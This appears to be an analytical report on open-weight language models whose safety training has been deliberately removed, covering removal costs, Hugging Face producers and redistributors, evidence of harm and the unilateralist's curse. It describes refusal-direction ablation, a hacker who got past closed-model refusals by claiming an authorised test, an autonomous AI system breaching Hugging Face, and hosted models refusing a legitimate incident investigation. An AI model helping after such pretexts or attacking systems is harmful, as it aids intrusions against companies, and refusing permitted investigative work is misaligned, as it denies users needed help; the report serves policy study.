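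To find out why, Kaya changed the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. These changes moved the models a few points either way, and the effects averaged out close to zero. The result of rounding therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors as well as their size. This explains why earlier audits contradicted one another, and why nobody can look up in advance whether "4-bit" is safe for a given model. The volunteer who converts Alder will most likely get a copy that refuses about as often as Alder does, and a 4-bit copy of Alder-Free is likewise no safer than Alder-Free.

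### What deliberate removal costs

Removing safety training on purpose was already cheap in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed it from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200, using one chip (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). A year later, Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model of that size at under $5.

The time required has fallen just as fast. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that, for models of roughly similar ability, removing safety training took hundreds of chip-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It also estimates that pre-training the 65-billion-parameter Llama model took more than 100 chip-years, or about a million chip-hours. Someone who removes the safety training from an open-weight model therefore uses perhaps a hundred-thousandth of the chip time the developer used, and often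 much less.

People who want an unrestricted model have reason to start from a finished chat model, because removing its safety training preserves most of its helpfulness. Many developers also publish the version from before post-training, which has little or no safety training to remove but works poorly as an assistant. *Token Buncher* (2025) estimates that turning such a version into an assistant takes 500 to 2,560 chip-hours, compared with one or two to undo the safety training of a finished chat model.

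The alteration does some damage. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest altered model in each of five families with its original. Scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 points, but truthfulness scores fell in all five models, by 1 to 3.5 points. The truthfulness test covers conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so a link between refusal and truthfulness scores isn't surprising.

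Models that reason at length before answering seem to lose more performance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other hard problems. Removing the refusal direction lowered their scores in all but two cases, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Young also cites a study in which altered models made more optimistic decisions on a task unrelated to refusal. Someone using such a model for business planning might not think to check for added optimism.

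I doubt that this damage deters many people. A user who wants a model that never refuses will often accept one that is 10% worse at competition mathematics, and some newer methods are designed to reduce the side effects.

Removing safety training also takes less skill than it used to, and skill was the last real obstacle. Lermen and colleagues had to know how to fine-tune a model and have examples of harmful answers to train it on. Refusal-direction ablation needs no such answers, and according to Young, fully automated software for it was publicly available by 2026, so the crime novelist in the Alder example could use it without knowing what a direction is. The software has also affected how many stripped models people publish.

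Lower costs therefore let more people decide whether a model keeps its safety training. When removing it took hundreds of chip-hours and a specialist, the people who could do so were mainly research groups, companies and a few determined amateurs. Now that removal takes a few dollars and about an hour, almost anyone who can run the model can do it. The largest models are a partial exception because of the hardware they need.

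## Who removes safety training, and who spreads the results?

Far fewer people have published a safety-stripped model than could now make one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that about a thousand Hugging Face accounts had done so by early March 2026. It also found that roughly another thousand accounts, mostly different ones, had republished those models in forms that run on ordinary computers. The study calls the people who strip models producers and those who repackage them redistributors.

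### How 10a Labs found the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to label stripped models, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and turned up 17,727 candidates. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted them. It rejected 30% as false positives and divided the rest like this:

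| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

An original is a model whose maker deliberately weakened its safety training, by any method. A compressed copy is a conversion of a model whose safety training someone else had already weakened. In the Alder example, the novelist's Alder-Free is an original and the volunteer's 4-bit version is a compressed copy. The hospital technician's model would not appear in the table even if it no longer refused any request, because the study covers only deliberate removal.

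No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. 10a Labs also didn't run the models, so in practice an "original" is a model whose publisher presents it as stripped. The count therefore misses people who strip a model and give it an innocent name, and includes people who advertise a removal that didn't work. Concealment may be fairly rare, since publishers who want downloads have a reason to advertise the removal.

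### The producers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers. About 640 of them (61%) published only one stripped model each, and together they made less than a fifth of the originals. The 22 most prolific accounts made 31%, an average of about 49 each.

The prolific producers tend to specialise. One has published 192 originals, mostly made from Chinese models. Another has been removing safety training by fine-tuning since January 2024. A third used automated software to remove it from models in 72 families in 79 days. At that pace, nobody can be weighing the risks of each release. This producer seems to have decided once that models should be available without refusals, and to have applied that decision to each new model.

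Most of these people appear to work alone or in small groups. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), an earlier survey of Hugging Face, gives that impression, though it rests largely on account names. Their motives are harder to establish. The developer of the leading automated software told NPR, in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), that a handful of big companies decide what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argued that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. In the same report, the head of an AI security company said that stripped models have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research, and several people on X said they used them to make pornography. A producer who uploads one model and never returns could have any of these motives, or may just have wanted to see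 whether it would work.

Producers mostly modify popular models. Western models, chiefly Llama, Gemma and Mistral, were the source for 57% of the repositories and Chinese models for 38%. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese share, and 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability. Producers also prefer models that people can run at home. About 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which fit on a laptop or a gaming graphics card.

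However, a releaser can't rely on a model's size to protect its safety training. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have removed safety training from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on a trillion-parameter model.

### The redistributors

Redistributors are about as numerous as producers, with at least 1,011 accounts. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, so the two groups together come to something like 1,800 accounts. But a few redistributors do most of the work:

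| Redistributor | Compressed copies | Share of all copies | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,905 | 36% | Takes requests from the public; partly automated; describes itself as a team |
| Second | 936 | 11% | Picks models whose names or descriptions mention removed safeguards |
| Third | 364 | 4% | Converts models of every kind in bulk, more than 26,000 so far |
| Fourth | 218 | 3% | A community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers |
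| Fifth | 127 | 2% | A three-person automated conversion service |

The top three accounts made 52% of the copies. Two of these accounts may belong to the same team, because the person behind the third says they are a member of the largest account's team.

These accounts differ a good deal in how much they focus on models stripped of safety training. The second-largest was looking for such models. The third converts almost anything, and stripped models are only about 1.4% of its output, based on the totals in the table. 10a Labs gives 6%, which is hard to reconcile with those totals, so its other figures of this kind deserve some caution. The largest account had about 3,000 public discussions on its request page, so many of its copies exist because a user asked for them. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate.

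Models stripped of their safety training pass through the same layer of intermediaries that *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes for open models in general, so the volunteer who converted both Alder and Alder-Free is a fairly realistic example.

Redistributors repackaged each original 2.4 times on average. The producer with 192 originals accounts for roughly 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine per model. Other producers' originals average slightly fewer than two copies each, and many of them may not have been copied at all.

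Sokhansanj's estimate of the share of downloads that went to quantized models is probably much too low, which makes redistributors seem less important than they are. In the survey, quantized models made up 47.5% of the repositories but received only 10.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj inferred quantization from labels, and could do so for only two-thirds of the models. The largest redistributor, which is known for compressed copies, alone received 21.5% of all downloads.

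### Why a deleted model stays available

A converted model is a complete file on a different account, so it stays online when the producer's page disappears, like the descendants of Alder-Free. It is often also hosted on another website that Hugging Face doesn't control. 10a Labs concludes that removing a producer does not meaningfully reduce availability.

This is an inference from the number of copies. 10a Labs did not test it directly by tracking what remained after an original was deleted. The closest thing to such a test came after the data collection, when the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that these models persist elsewhere but gives no count. If that account had made the only compressed version of a model, that version presumably disappeared too, at least until someone made another.

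Redistributors therefore look easier to target than producers. 10a Labs calls them the narrowest point in the supply, and all 8,164 copies it counted were on one platform. That platform could have removed half of those copies by acting against three accounts.

The effect might not last. Converting models is largely mechanical, so other people can take over the work. Sokhansanj describes an individual who had made many of the most popular conversions but had become much less active by 2025, when a different account was hosting nearly a fifth of the models in the survey. People can also strip a model again. If Hugging Face deleted every stripped version of Llama, it would still host the original, and anyone with the automated software could strip it again fairly quickly. Copying made stripped models durable when removing safety training was difficult, but a stripped model could probably survive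 without many copies now that removal is easy.

Deleting an original does have some effect. According to Sokhansanj, further modification works much worse on an already quantized model. A 4-bit copy is good enough to chat with, but a producer who hoped to merge or retrain the stripped model would be worse off without the full-precision file.

### What automation changed

Before November 2025, a producer needed a working knowledge of a model's internals to remove its safety training. Free software released around then reduced the job to a single command. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, with new ones appearing about three times as fast as before.

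The software accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or more than 180 a month. If nobody would have made those models without it, it explains about three-quarters of the increase. The true share could be higher, because 38% of all originals don't record which tool their makers used. It could also be lower, because the software may have replaced older methods for people who would have removed the safety training anyway, and because an average over 22 months hides any growth that was already under way.

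Money had evidently not been keeping many people from removing safety training. Arditi and colleagues had shown that by mid-2024 removing it from a large model took only a few dollars' worth of computing, yet the number of modified models released stayed modest for more than a year afterwards. That number jumped when the work stopped requiring expertise.

People who used the software were also more likely to make more than one model. About 49% stopped after one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. Software users made 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who used one common form of fine-tuning. So automation increased the number of people who remove safety training and let each of them do it more often. The second effect expands users' options less, since a fifth stripped version of the same model adds little.

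### A commissioned model

Companies are involved as well as hobbyists. 10a Labs traced one model to an order from a company that sells access to 144 AI models, most of them made by others. The company wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests, so it commissioned a well-known producer to make one from an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The company reported that the result refused only 2.2% of the time on its own measure.

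The company offered the model through its API, and the weights were also public. Redistributors, including two of the three largest, then treated the model as they would a hobbyist's upload and published 73 repackaged versions on Hugging Face. On GitHub, 77 projects use the model or the company's API. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot sold to criminals.

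The company could close the account of a project that uses its API, and the project would stop working until its developer found a substitute. It can do nothing about a project that runs one of the 73 repackaged versions. 10a Labs gives a single total for both kinds of project, so the number of each is unknown.

This chain of decisions is longer than in the Alder example. The original developer published the weights, the company ordered a version with the safety training removed, and the producer agreed to make it. Redistributors then converted that version, and programmers built on it. The original developer took part only in the first of these decisions. By the end, neither the developer nor the company that had paid for the work could recall the model.

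### What programmers build with stripped models

10a Labs searched GitHub in the same way for applications that use, recommend or default to a stripped model, and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each. The rest included coding tools and 92 projects for erotic role-play or stories.

The study classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. These were the only two labels, so no application could count as harmless. A program that helps novelists write crime scenes would be ambiguous at best. The malicious label covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine of the projects were dedicated malware generators. The 25% figure therefore roughly describes how programmers present their projects and does not estimate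 how much crime they lead to.

Most of the projects are obscure. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. The 109 applications built on one producer's models have 4,264 of those stars, more than a third.

Programmers choose from a much narrower range of models than producers offer. Of the applications, 499 (30%) use a single family of stripped models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to a popular registry that lists the family by default and lets programmers install it with one command. The descriptions of 43% of applications mention that registry, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Whoever decided to list that family probably did more to increase its use than hundreds of producers did for their own models.

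The timing supports the same conclusion. Programmers were starting about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in the middle of 2025, months before the automated software multiplied the supply of stripped models. 10a Labs attributes this to the registry, which was maturing at the time. But the registry may be only part of the cause, because open models were also improving and AI coding tools were making it easier to write applications of every kind.

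The GitHub search is also incomplete. The site returns at most 1,000 results per query, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese searches, and it excludes private projects.

### Why the totals differ

Other counts of stripped models range from about 6,000 to 11,000 and don't rise steadily. An NPR report carried by WYSU put the number on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 in July. According to the article, the platform has since taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

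| Source | Date of count | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text-generating models matching any of 18 search terms, copies included |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Matches for 55 terms plus 15 producers' full output, after sorting |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models stripped by refusal-direction ablation |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models carrying one of three common tags |

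The news reports counted one method or a few tags, which a redistributor may not copy when converting a model, while 10a Labs searched more widely and included merges and datasets. The drop from 12,360 to 6,500 therefore doesn't mean that stripped models are disappearing. The 3,471 originals are a better measure of how many times producers removed safety training, because each of the larger totals counts the same removal again whenever someone repackages the model.

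Sokhansanj's total probably includes some models whose safety training was never removed. Two of the search terms were spellings of "role-play", and a model tuned to play characters may still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort its matches by intent, but no one did this for Sokhansanj's. If a similar share, 30%, were false positives, about 6,000 models would be left.

All of these methods rely on publishers to label their models honestly. An alternative is to use the links between models. Lin and colleagues, cited by 10a Labs, mapped these links and trained a program on a small set of examples to recognise models whose safety training had been removed, and it identified about 11,000.

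### Whether the labels are accurate

Sokhansanj also tested whether labelled models behave as their labels describe, by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the modified models, the figure in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*; the peer-reviewed version gives 80.0%. GPT-5 rated the answers, and its ratings matched Sokhansanj's own for 99% of a sample of 300.

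The gap is too large to be an accident, but the 80% figure needs careful interpretation. Sokhansanj counted partial compliance as compliance and chose large, recent models that looked modified, one from each family, so they were not a random sample. Some requests were for drug recipes or phishing scripts, while others, such as a request for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, would be unsafe only under Chinese law. For harmful instructions alone, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

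Hadley's test for Tech Against Terrorism used only requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism. Two stripped models from public repositories complied with 89% and 100% of them. Together with Sokhansanj's results, this suggests that most models labelled as stripped have lost most of their refusals. There are exceptions, such as the derivative in Han and Takahashi's experiment that scored almost as well on safety as its original. Even so, falsely labelled models are unlikely to make up much of 10a Labs' total.

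### Half a percent of public models

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to 华尔街见闻. Excluding datasets, 10a Labs' total is 12,182 stripped models, copies and merges, or 0.5% of the January figure and 0.4% of the July figure. The originals alone make up a little over 0.1%.

Deliberate removal is therefore rare among people who publish models. Many of the platform's models never had safety training to remove, so the fairest comparison is with other derivatives. Qwen models account for roughly 3,700 of 10a Labs' repositories, and Hugging Face counted between 113,000 and 200,000 Qwen derivatives that spring, depending on the definition. About 2% to 3% of Qwen derivatives are thus openly labelled as having had their safety training removed. The proportion that lost refusals by accident could be much larger, but none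 of these studies tested for it.

A share of uploads is a poor guide to use, though. The models in Sokhansanj's survey had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than one ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Stripped models are therefore a small part of what people download, but those with a known count averaged about 5,500 downloads each, on a platform where most models never reach 200. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads. Someone who wants an unrestricted model needs only one that works, and those five accounts would still offer plenty if every other producer and redistributor stopped.

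## Do safety-stripped models add to harm?

A safety-stripped model adds to harm only if someone uses it to do damage they could not have done as easily without it. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They concluded that research at the time could not show how much open models added to the risks of existing technology. There is more evidence now, but most of it concerns open models in general, and only a little concerns safety-stripped ones.

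### What would the person have used instead?

A safety-stripped model adds little to harm if an alternative would have worked nearly as well, however many harmful requests the model answers. Someone planning a fraud, for example, could use a search engine, which will find plenty of scam letters but won't tailor them to a victim. They could lie to a closed model about their purpose, though the company might notice and close the account. Or they could download an open model that never had strong safeguards.

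The effect of removing safety training is also separate from that of releasing the model. The novelist's Alder-Free could add a good deal of risk if Alder refuses firmly and is the most capable open model available. But if Alder hardly refuses anything, most of the added risk came from the company's own release.

For hacking, the second case seems closer to the truth. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open models in simulated attacks in mid-2026, and their safeguards did little to interfere. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal, so a criminal willing to retry would not need a version with its safety training removed.

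### What *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for unguarded models and then for the applications that run on them. They started with 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, most of which they found by searching for terms like "uncensored". They labelled 1,218 as lacking safeguards and another 1,218 as having them, based on the models' descriptions.

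Many descriptions don't mention whether a model refuses anything, but they may name a parent model or a training dataset. The researchers turned these links into a network and trained a program to classify each model by its own description and those of its neighbours. For example, a model fine-tuned from an unguarded parent on a dataset of toxic replies is probably unguarded too. The program correctly classified about 99% of models with known labels, compared with 74% for a keyword search. It classified 11,598 of the models as uncensored.

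Lin and colleagues then gave 55 harmful requests to 84 of the uncensored models and 22 guarded ones. The uncensored models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the guarded ones. Models made by refusal-direction ablation answered 68%, while the models they came from answered 13%. Removing safety training therefore makes a large difference to someone who asks directly, but the test didn't measure the difference for someone prepared to disguise the request.

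In this study, "uncensored" is a broader category than "safety-stripped" because it includes models that never had safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are the original developers' own releases, led by the base version of Mistral 7B with about 20 million downloads. Those seven had about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the roughly 179 million that the study's average implies for all 11,598 models. A large share of the people using unguarded models therefore didn't need anyone to remove a model's safeguards.

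The researchers found 52 websites and 229 open-source programs that use these models. The study's abstract refers to hundreds of malicious applications, but its detailed counts come to 57:

| Service classed as malicious | Websites | Open-source programs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit role-play | 37 | 11 |
| Explicit storytelling | 8 | 3 |
| Hacking and malicious code | 10 | 0 |
| Applications offering at least one | 43 | 14 |

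Most of these are sex chatbots and story generators, which adults can lawfully use in many countries. Lin and colleagues describe most of the open-source programs as benign and class 6% as malicious. 10a Labs reported 25% for GitHub applications, but it used a looser definition.

One service with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. It banned them and began removing them, but users disguised new ones to get around the ban. The service offered two safety-stripped models under new names, both quantized by a redistributor. Subscribers on higher tiers could also use GPT-4, so the service did not rely on stripped models alone.

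The researchers also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned these models. Twenty of the 32 advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build one. This is good evidence that some criminals are interested in unguarded models and pay for them. It doesn't show how many people those criminals harmed, or whether they would have done the same harm without these models.

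### Evidence from real attacks

By late 2026, there was much stronger evidence that attackers use open models. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. The agency attributed the increase largely to widely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Two months earlier, on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

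The NCSC statement, as reported, doesn't mention stripped derivatives. Attackers may have used them, or may have found that an original release refused too few requests to hinder them. The agency noted that the weaknesses were familiar, that the tools gave attackers no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. By this account, AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

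Open models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. By AISI's figures, one long run on a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can get this saving by using the original open models, so it comes from their release and not from the removal of safety training.

In one documented case, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, watched an attacker switch from a model with safeguards, which refused a task, to a stripped, uncensored version, which did it without question. But Talos also found that attackers usually did not need to switch, because the models complied when told that the work was permitted. This attacker might have got the same help by rewording the request.

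The best-described example of persuading a model to drop its objections involves closed models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes how a hacker with little skill broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. The two models flagged ten of his requests in total across more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past each objection by softening the wording and repeating that he had permission. Uren argues that the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own machine. If so, the main advantage to him would be that no company could see what he was doing or close his account.

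Criminals still seemed to prefer closed models in July 2026, according to an analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), because open models took more expertise and computing power to run. In *LLMs & Ransomware*, SentinelOne reports growing interest in open models and predicts that the more capable ransomware groups will eventually run their own by default. SentinelOne sells protection against such groups, but its overall judgement is fairly restrained. It concludes that AI speeds up their operations without transforming them.

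These comparisons probably understate the use of open models. Anthropic runs Claude on its own systems, so it can study misuse, and it has published data on 832 accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid that monitoring. When someone runs a stripped model at home, investigators learn of it only if the attacker makes a mistake, such as leaving files on a server.

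A stripped model can also harm the person who downloads it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five supposedly uncensored models that carried malicious instructions or software. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November. Not every download led to an infection, because two of the models had no trigger until 26 November. The publishers apparently expected that people looking for a model without refusals would run a stranger's file.

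### Biology and sexual imagery

The evidence on hacking doesn't transfer easily to other dangers, as AISI itself warns. A model helping with a computer attack can often run its own code and check whether it worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so good answers from a model help but aren't enough.

Both sides of the wider argument can cite the International AI Safety Reports. The AI Frontiers article *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) quotes the 2025 edition's finding that AI's real-world effect on the ability to make pandemic pathogens was unclear. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, cite a warning that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people with biological experiments. These can both be right, since the first describes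 the evidence so far and the second is a forecast.

Removing safety training from a language model can only expose biological knowledge that is already in the weights. Removing it from gpt-oss, for example, should expose less than it otherwise would because OpenAI filtered the model's training data. The marginal risk from removing safety training therefore varies even among models that refused equally often beforehand.

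Derivatives of image models can add abilities as well as remove restrictions. An adapter can let an image generator reproduce a particular person's face or produce sexual content that the developer left out of the training data. The harm is also more direct, because a fake sexual image of a real person can hurt that person as soon as someone shares it, without the need for a laboratory or a vulnerable computer.

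Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but each one took skill and time. One adapter lets everyone who downloads it make as many as they like. This suggests that the marginal risk is higher for image derivatives than for most stripped language models. The earlier counts don't measure how high that risk is, because every adapter counts as one derivative, whether it is for a watercolour style or a classmate's face.

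### What stripped models are good for

Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

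Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work, and that the attacking agents ran on OpenAI models. So Anthropic's safeguards obstructed a company investigating a crime, although an earlier Opus had helped a hacker who claimed to have permission. Hugging Face said that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

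The episode is a strong argument for having open models available but a weaker one for stripping them, because Hugging Face names the original GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention a stripped version. But if every capable open model had refused as Anthropic's did, the investigators would have had good reason to want a stripped version.

Publishers' descriptions suggest several other uses. Among the models that Lin and colleagues classified as uncensored, 807 are advertised for unrestricted coding, 413 for offensive security work, and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. Security testers have to attack systems to find their weaknesses, and a question about anatomy can trigger a refusal meant for something else. Another 2,369 are advertised for explicit storytelling, a category that would include the novelist's Alder-Free. Some people also want help with political subjects, as with the poem about Taiwan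 in Sokhansanj's tests.

Stripped models can also help researchers. Lin and colleagues collected the harmful answers from their tests into a benchmark for other safety researchers. A researcher training a filter to recognise extremist propaganda needs examples of it, and a model that refuses to write propaganda can't supply them.

These benefits need the same scrutiny as the harms. A novelist may be able to get help from a closed model by explaining that the murder is fictional, and an original release that rarely refuses may be enough for a security tester. Adapting a model to a small language is valuable, but it doesn't usually require removing the safety training. The descriptions also show only what publishers intended, not how many people benefited.

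### The dispute over net harm

People who worry about open releases mostly accept that today's stripped models add limited harm, but they worry that the harm will grow as the models improve. Özcan and colleagues note that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI released it. OpenAI had concluded from its own worst-case tests that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes as the available models change.

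The baseline for measuring marginal risk moves because each release becomes part of what people compare the next one with. Suppose each new model makes attackers 5% more effective than the models already available do. A developer could correctly report a small marginal risk every time, but after ten releases attackers would be about 63% more effective than at the start.

AISI's measurements support the premise that open models are catching up. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Closed models still give defenders a head start, but it is shorter. Once an open model reaches a given level, people can use that capability without being monitored. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, made the same complaint in November 2026, when he said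 that near-frontier capability was now available to anyone, whatever their intentions, as Stokel-Walker reported.

The opposing argument is that restrictions have definite drawbacks and doubtful benefits. An AI Frontiers article argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't control. It points out that others can block harm later. For example, banks can stop suspicious payments and laboratories can control dangerous materials. If the best models stay closed, everyone else has to rent them from a few companies, unable to inspect or adapt them.

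*Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street, questions whether restrictions contain a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, two security firms had obtained comparable results on the same code by combining older open models. Their task was probably easier, since Anthropic had already shown that the code contained serious flaws. The example also supports concerns about open models, because if they can find such flaws, attackers can use them to do so.

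Some arguments against precaution have held up better than others. In August 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That has since become hard to maintain for hacking, because an unskilled man broke into 14 companies and the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. The article's narrower claim, that open models had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe, is less affected, because nothing in the NCSC's account amounts to a catastrophe. R Street's argument about containment has also held up fairly well, though it applies better to one company's restrictions than to restraint by all companies.

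On balance, open models seem to add to cybercrime by making it cheaper and harder to monitor, but removing their safety training seems to have added little further harm so far. It could add more if developers train future models to refuse more reliably, because attackers would then have more reason to look for a version without refusals.

Critics of precaution ask for evidence that stripped models add to harm, and some kinds should change their minds. One would be a series of serious attacks in which investigators showed that the attackers used a stripped model and had failed with the original and with closed models. Another would be a controlled trial in which beginners with a stripped model got much further on a dangerous task than beginners with a search engine or the unmodified model.

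The same trial could change the other side's view if the groups did about equally well. That view could also change if, over a year or two, open models kept improving but successful attacks fell because defenders had used their head start to fix the weaknesses. Either way, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used and whether anyone had altered it. Public accounts of attacks, including the NCSC's, often leave this out.

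## Does the unilateralist's curse describe this situation?

Popular open-weight models reliably end up with versions whose safety training has been removed, although most people who could make such a version never do. The unilateralist's curse is a theory of how an act can happen even when nearly everyone able to do it decides against it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set it out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using examples such as geoengineering and press leaks. Their formula applies quite well to models with safety training removed, but their account of why people act fits only some of the people who make them. Their remedy suits the companies that first release models better than the people who alter them.

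### One yes is enough

In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one expects the benefits to outweigh the harms and releases them, and the temperature falls for everybody. In a real case, Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

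The mathematical version has N people, each of whom could carry out some act alone. They all want what is best for everyone. The act has a true value V*, which is positive if it would do good overall and negative if it would do harm, but nobody knows it. Each person forms an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average out to zero, so the estimates are not systematically too high or too low.

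Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. If V* is negative, a person goes ahead only when their error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V*. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

Nothing happens only if all N people avoid this mistake, which has probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

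Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* = −3. A person then has to overestimate the act's value by three standard deviations to go ahead, which happens about 0.1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance that somebody acts is 13%, and with 1,000 it is 74%, even though each person's judgement is as good as before. If the act is less harmful, with V* = −1, four people are enough to bring the chance to about 50%.

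The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and larger groups tend to contain more extreme optimists. Bostrom and colleagues took the idea from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As a group grows, the average of its independent estimates usually gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate moves further from it.

Having more people decide independently helps when V*, the true value of the act, is positive, because the act then goes ahead unless everyone underestimates it. The curse is therefore a problem only for harmful acts, and even the sign of V* is uncertain for models stripped of their safety training, because there is little evidence of the harm they add.

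### Where producers depart from the model

Some producers may be acting for the common good, as the unilateralist's curse assumes. The software developer who defended unrestricted models to NPR was making an argument about what is good for society, and could be wrong. But a company that commissions a model stripped of its safety training to sell access to it has a commercial motive, and someone who wants help with a fraud hasn't misjudged the common good. In a note to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) distinguish two ways in which self-interest can lead to a bad result. People may gain from something that harms others, or they may overestimate what they will gain, and better judgement would correct only the second.

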